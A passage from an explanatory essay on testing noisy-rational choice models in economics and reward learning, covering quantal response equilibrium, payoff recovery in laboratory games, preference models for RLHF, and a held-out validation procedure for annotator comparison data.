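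In the Vienna experiment, the advantage of flexible noise carried over to students left out of the estimation, so the extra flexibility captured something that people had in common. With less data, the same flexibility can lead to false rejections. Hoelzemann and colleagues simulated players who followed QRE with lopsided errors. Their flexible test rejected the model 16% of the time with 200 rounds of data, rather than the intended 5%, which they compare to overfitting. With 2,000 rounds, the rate fell to 8%.

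Economists call a model portable if it works outside the setting in which they fitted it. Theory seems to help models do this even when data are plentiful. *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025) combined machine learning with a behavioural theory called BEAST. The hybrid predicted choices in new experimental contexts better than direct extrapolation from existing data.

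### Recovering payoffs that the experimenter knows

Reward learning aims to infer what people want, and predicting their choices is only a means to that end. Laboratory games allow a direct test, because a researcher can treat a known payoff as unknown, infer it from people's play, and compare the estimate with the true value. Noti (2021) did this in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, using data that Selten and Thorsten Chmura had published in 2008. The experiment had 12 games, each with two actions per player, and 108 sessions. In each session, eight people played one game for 200 rounds.

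Each game has eight payoffs. Noti hid one at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the session's average choice frequencies. With QRE, this means solving the Boltzmann formula for the missing payoff. Suppose Up pays an unknown amount x if the opponent plays Left and nothing otherwise, while Down pays 4 against Left and 8 against Right. If the opponent plays Left 60% of the time, Down is worth 5.6 on average. If the player chooses Up 70% of the time and β is 1.05, the value Noti used, Up must be worth ln(0.7/0.3)/1.05, or 0.81, more than Down. So 0.6x = 6.41, and x is 10.7. In Nash equilibrium, a player who uses both actions must be indifferent between them, so 0.6x = 5.6, and x is 9.3.

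Noti compared six methods. All the hidden payoffs were between 0 and 22, and the estimates had to stay in that range:

| Method | Root mean squared error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 82% |
| QRE | 2.82 | 83% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 69% |

The quantal regret method assumes that people are more likely to play in ways that leave them with little regret. A player's regret is the amount by which the best single action, repeated in every round, would have beaten what the player earned. Despite its name, the method is not QRE, and it doesn't require players to be in equilibrium. In the two sampling models, players respond perfectly to a small sample of past play. In the impulse model, they shift towards whichever action would have earned more in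 the previous round.

QRE's advantage over Nash equilibrium was statistically significant, so allowing for noise helps to recover the players' true payoffs. The difference between QRE and quantal regret was not significant. An error of 2.82 is about 13% of the range of payoffs. If the true payoffs were spread evenly over that range, guessing 11 every time would give an error of about 6.4.

QRE was usually close but sometimes far off. One likely reason is that the last step of the calculation divides by the probability that the opponent plays Left. If that probability is 20%, an error of 0.5 in the value of Up becomes an error of 2.5 in x.

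The test was also easier than real reward learning. Seven of the eight payoffs were known, and so was β, which earlier researchers had fitted to these same games using the true payoffs. A stricter version would estimate β from 11 games and recover the payoffs in the twelfth. Noti tried this for the corresponding parameter of quantal regret, and the results hardly changed. But even the stricter version needs games with known payoffs to estimate β, and someone who infers a reward from ordinary behaviour has none.

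Selten and Chmura found no significant differences among QRE, the two sampling models and the impulse model in how well they predicted play. When Noti used these models to recover payoffs, the sampling models did significantly better than the impulse model. So models that predict play about equally well can differ in how well they recover payoffs.

### Demonstrations and comparisons of behaviour

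Researchers in reward learning have run similar tests on sequences of actions. Under the usual Boltzmann policy, each error is independent of the last, but people's errors are often habitual. Suppose a cook can walk round a counter equally quickly in either direction and has gone left nine times in a row. The Boltzmann policy still gives a 50% chance of going left the tenth time.

In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Cassidy Laidlaw and Anca Dragan (2022) applied the noise to whole policies instead of single actions. In their model, a person draws one policy, with better policies more likely, and then keeps to it. After a few left turns, policies that favour the left become much more probable, so the model predicts another left turn. When tested on people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, the model predicted their actions about as well as models trained to imitate human play,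 and it needed far less human data. This supports the idea that people tend towards good behaviour with some error, but it is evidence against the assumption that the errors are independent from one step to the next.

Comparisons between clips of behaviour raise a different problem, which concerns the reward rather than the noise. The standard model assumes that people choose between clips according to the sum of the rewards in each. Bradley Knox and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, suggested that people instead judge how good the decisions were. They define the regret of a clip, when actions have certain results, as

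regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)]

where V is the most reward obtainable from a state onwards. This is the reward lost through poor decisions during the clip, and it differs from the regret in Noti's study, which compares a player's earnings with those from a single repeated action.

Suppose a driver loses 1 unit of reward for every move and gains 50 on reaching a destination ten moves away. In one clip the car makes three moves towards the destination, and in another it makes three moves away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the standard model predicts an even split. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 6, because the car has wasted three moves and needs three more to get back. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 99.8% of the time.

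Knox and colleagues tested the regret and summed-reward models on people's choices between clips from a driving task with known rewards. The regret model predicted the choices better, and the rewards learned with it produced driving that matched the true rewards more closely. Both models use the same logistic formula, so a researcher who responded to the summed-reward model's failure by changing the noise distribution would have changed the wrong assumption.

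Another approach is to bring people's choices closer to whichever model a developer assumes, instead of changing the model. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of doing this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They showed people the quantities that choices depend on in the model, trained them to use those quantities, or reworded the question. All three had significant effects.

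Getting annotators to choose the way a preference model assumes could make inferred rewards more accurate, as long as it changes how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. A developer can only show people the summed reward or regret of each clip if the reward is already known, so it is more useful to train annotators on a task with known rewards and then have them label a new one. But if trained annotators fit the regret model well, their choices are evidence about the effect of the training, not about how people naturally choose. A developer also can't assume that a reward model fitted to trained annotators will predict the choices of untrained ones.

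### A procedure for preference data

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a simple way to test the Boltzmann model on pairs. Brown and Young trained AI agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then put them in new mazes with two objects and recorded which they reached first. There were 100 attempts at each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. The researchers divided the data into four parts, used three to give each object a score, and predicted the fourth from those scores. For 108 agents, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7% of held-out pairs.

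The subjects were trained agents, so the result is not evidence about people. It is also weak evidence for the Boltzmann formula, because Brown and Young scored only the direction of each preference. A prediction of 51% counted as correct even if the true share was 99%. Any model that ranks the objects in the same order would have scored equally well, whatever noise distribution it assumed.

A developer could adapt the design to people who compare AI responses and make it more demanding:

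1. Collect 12 responses to each of several prompts, and have 30 people compare every pair. Each prompt then has 66 pairs.
2. Hold back a quarter of the pairs for each prompt, making sure that the rest still connect all 12 responses.
3. Fix everything that might vary, such as a rule that lowers β for long responses, before looking at the held-back pairs.
4. Fit one reward per response to the remaining pairs, predict the share for each held-back pair, and calculate the squared error.
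5. Compare that error with the error of predicting 50% every time and with the error that chance alone would cause.
6. Repeat the fit on invented shares to see how well the model would have done on arbitrary data.
7. Test the fitted rewards on labels from new people. For a reward model that scores text, also test it on new prompts.

The fifth step matters because 30 labels give only a rough estimate of a share. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points. Suppose the squared error is 0.050 for the constant prediction and 0.015 for the Boltzmann model, and chance accounts for 0.006 of each. The model's completeness is then 0.035/0.044, or about 80%. Without the correction for chance, it would be 0.035/0.050, or 70%.

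It would also help to test a second model on the same split, such as the one with extra scores for cyclic preferences. If it fits the training pairs better than the noisy-rational model but predicts the held-back pairs worse, its extra parameters have mostly fit noise. If it predicts the held-back pairs better, the labels contain a pattern that a single reward can't represent.

### Accurate predictions from a wrong reward

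A bias that affects every choice in the same way makes choices easier to predict. The smoker who wants to quit will probably accept the next cigarette, and annotators who favour concise answers will also favour them in the held-back pairs. A reward model that has learned such a bias can come close to 100% completeness. Predicting behaviour in new environments would expose some wrong rewards, as in the example of the worker's last month, but not all.

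Wright and Leyton-Brown found a related problem in quantal level-k. In the fitted model, more sophisticated players seemed to believe that less sophisticated ones had a β of 0.05, although the estimate for those players was 0.16. People may really make this mistake, or the low value may compensate for something the model leaves out, namely that sophisticated players expect some opponents to choose at random. A simpler model that included this expectation predicted slightly better, with two parameters instead of five. A reward fitted to people's choices can compensate for missing parts of a model in the same way, and accurate predictions won't show which part of the fitted reward is the actual reward.

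Testing the model on a different kind of judgment would be more informative than testing it on more of the same kind. A developer could fit rewards to quick labels and use them to predict what the same people choose when they have time to check both answers. If quick labels differ from careful ones only because they are noisier, careful checking should multiply all the log odds by the same factor, and no majority should change sides. Suppose only 38% of quick labels favour the better but longer of two answers. If the quick labels are only noisier, the careful share must be below 38%. If it rises to 73% instead, the reward fitted to the quick labels ranked the two answers in the wrong order, even if it predicted other quick labels well.
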